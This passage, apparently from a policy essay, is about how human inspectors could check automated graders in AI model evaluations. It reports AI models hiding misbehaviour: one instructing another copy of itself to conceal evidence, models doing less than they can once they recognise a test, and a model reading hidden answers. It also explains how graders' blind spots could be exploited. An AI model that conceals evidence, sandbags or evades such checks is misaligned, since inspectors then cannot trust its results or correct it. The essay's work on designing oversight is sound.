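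These figures are only an illustration, because the study was small and reading an X-ray has little in common with reading a long transcript. An inspectorate's catch rates could be far higher or lower. The order of the rows is more useful than the numbers, but that order depends on whether unaided inspectors are better at finding wrong all-clears, which the inspectorate would have to measure.

### Where the analogy is weak

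Evaluating AI models differs from screening for tumours because a developer may well know what the evaluation misses. Suppose a grader recognises 19 of 20 equally common kinds of dangerous behaviour and never recognises the twentieth. If developers don't know this, one dangerous case in 20 gets past the grader. If one of them finds out, that developer can get past it every time. The grader's average catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it would catch a developer determined to cheat. Even an honest arrangement can give a developer the chance to find such gaps. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but an inspecting body could not let a developer it inspects see its tests.

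The model may also hide things. According to METR, in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, and would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. If models can do this, a clean transcript is weaker evidence than a clean mammogram, and studies of pilots and radiologists will make the inspector's job look easier than it is.

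Radiologists can also learn later from a biopsy whether their reading was right. A wrongly cleared model may do no visible harm for years, or cause harm that nobody traces back to it, so its inspector may not learn of the mistake. The audits of coding benchmarks are the closest equivalent to a biopsy, and they needed five or six engineers for each task.

People will sometimes disagree about what the right answer would have been. Martino Lena points out that developers judge what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that the law doesn't require them to disclose these judgements as decisions. The same difficulty applies to METR's three figures. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest software work, but if an agreement concerns dangerous hacking ability, a model that breaks into the test environment to steal the answers has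 arguably shown that ability.

An inspection could last for days, whereas the breast-screening readers and the online workers made each decision quickly. The extra time should mostly help the inspector, who can consult a colleague or ask for another run. Gastelum and colleagues expect this kind of process to filter out many false positives in nuclear safeguards, because an analyst who receives an alarm passes it to someone more senior. An all-clear does not automatically get a second review. They also expect experienced safeguards staff to decide more like novices when they face unfamiliar technology. Inspectors may be in that position much of the time, because new AI models arrive every few months.

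Political pressure might make inspectors distrust the machine rather than trust it too much. This is conjecture, though the Israeli military personnel who were less willing to approve strikes based on an AI system's information show that people don't always defer when the stakes are high. An inspector whose government regards the declaring state as a rival may doubt every all-clear, while a colleague from a state allied with it may doubt every alarm. The average of their judgments could look balanced even if each inspector were wrong half the time.

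Governments can also act on an alarm before anyone has checked it thoroughly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could review it. Whether or not the order was justified, an inspector who remembers this case knows that a false alarm can also be disruptive.

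### A review procedure and its price

An inspecting body could have each inspector grade a sample of transcripts before she sees the automated grader's marks, the score or the verdict, so that she forms her own judgement, which aided inspectors lack. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro worked in roughly this way. For an all-clear on a dangerous capability, most of the sample should come from runs that the grader marked as failures, because successes mismarked as failures can produce a wrong all-clear. The sample should also include a few runs marked as successes, and the inspector should not be told how it was chosen, so that the selection doesn't reveal the marks.

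How many transcripts she needs depends on how common the fault is. In the SWE-bench Verified example, 82 of the 130 failures were the benchmark's fault. If she recognises a fault 70% of the time, ten random failures would turn up about four. Rarer faults take much longer to find. If the grader is wrong on a share *g* of runs and she recognises a share *d* of its errors, the chance that she finds at least one in *n* transcripts is

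1 − (1 − *g* × *d*)ⁿ.

Suppose an inspector has a 70% chance of noticing a grader's error when reading a transcript that contains one (*d* = 0.7). To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one error, the inspector needs to read 85 transcripts if the grader is wrong on 5% of runs, or 427 if it is wrong on 1%. At an hour per transcript, that takes about two working weeks at the 5% error rate and over ten at the 1% rate.

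A random sample is also likely to miss a single decisive run. If only one transcript among 500 shows the dangerous behaviour, a random sample of 85 has only a 17% chance of including it. The body could have an AI model from a different developer rank all the transcripts by how suspicious they look, then give the inspector the top-ranked ones along with the random sample. The ranking reintroduces automation bias, so she should not know which transcripts came from it.

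The second part is to plant faulty runs that copy real ones. One might contain a correct solution that the tests rejected, and another a model that read the hidden answers. In a third, the model might write that it is probably in a test and then do less than it can. A separate team would prepare these runs and remove them before anyone calculates the official score. The inspected state could still claim that the inspecting body had forged evidence against it, so the team could give a neutral party a sealed list of the planted runs before the review starts.

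However carefully inspectors are tested with seeded errors, nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of. While Epoch believed that 7% of its problems were wrong, it would not have seeded errors at close to the true rate. A high catch rate on seeded errors means only that inspectors find the known kinds of fault, and an inspecting body should describe it that way.

When an inspector's grades differ from the machine's, the inspection body should rerun the tasks before it accuses anyone, so that a mistaken challenge does less harm. A second inspector could run different tasks, or give the model the same tasks with more time and other tools, which would be more useful than rereading the report. The European Commission's power to run its own evaluations shows that the law can provide for this kind of testing.

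Rerunning a test won't expose a model that recognises tests, because it may recognise the second one as well. Inspectors need to see how the model behaves in ordinary use. METR thinks traditional testing before release can't rule out learned evasion, because ruling it out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes one possible answer, "embedded evaluation", in which outside experts get access similar to an employee's over an extended period. The AI Office will hold a workshop on it in January 2027. Experts who spend months among a company's staff may come to share its view of the risks, and the Commission is asking whether to rotate them or impose a waiting period before they can take other jobs.

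Finally, the body should publish its catch rates, with separate figures for wrong all-clears and false alarms, and the share of correct reports that its inspectors wrongly challenged. One overall figure would hide the weakness that matters most. But a detailed table of the faults inspectors miss would help anyone who wants to cheat, so the body could show the breakdown by type of fault only to a small group of auditors.

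An inspector would also need a firm right to publish. METR says it did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI reviewed its post, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The staff costs look manageable. If each report takes 85 hours of sampling and 15 hours of seeded runs, 40 reports a year take 4,000 hours, or about two full-time inspectors. Adding a second inspector to every report raises that to about four, not counting reruns and the team that prepares the seeds. Finding people who can recognise a faulty grade in a transcript about hacking or virology will be harder than paying them. The Commission has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent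 external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*), and its next workshop will cover who should grade the evaluators.

States may object more to publishing the figures than to the cost. If the body reports that its inspectors catch 60% of planted faults, any government that dislikes a finding can point out that they miss 40%. The body would have to accept that, because without the figure neither it nor the states that rely on it could tell whether the inspectors are catching the machine's errors.
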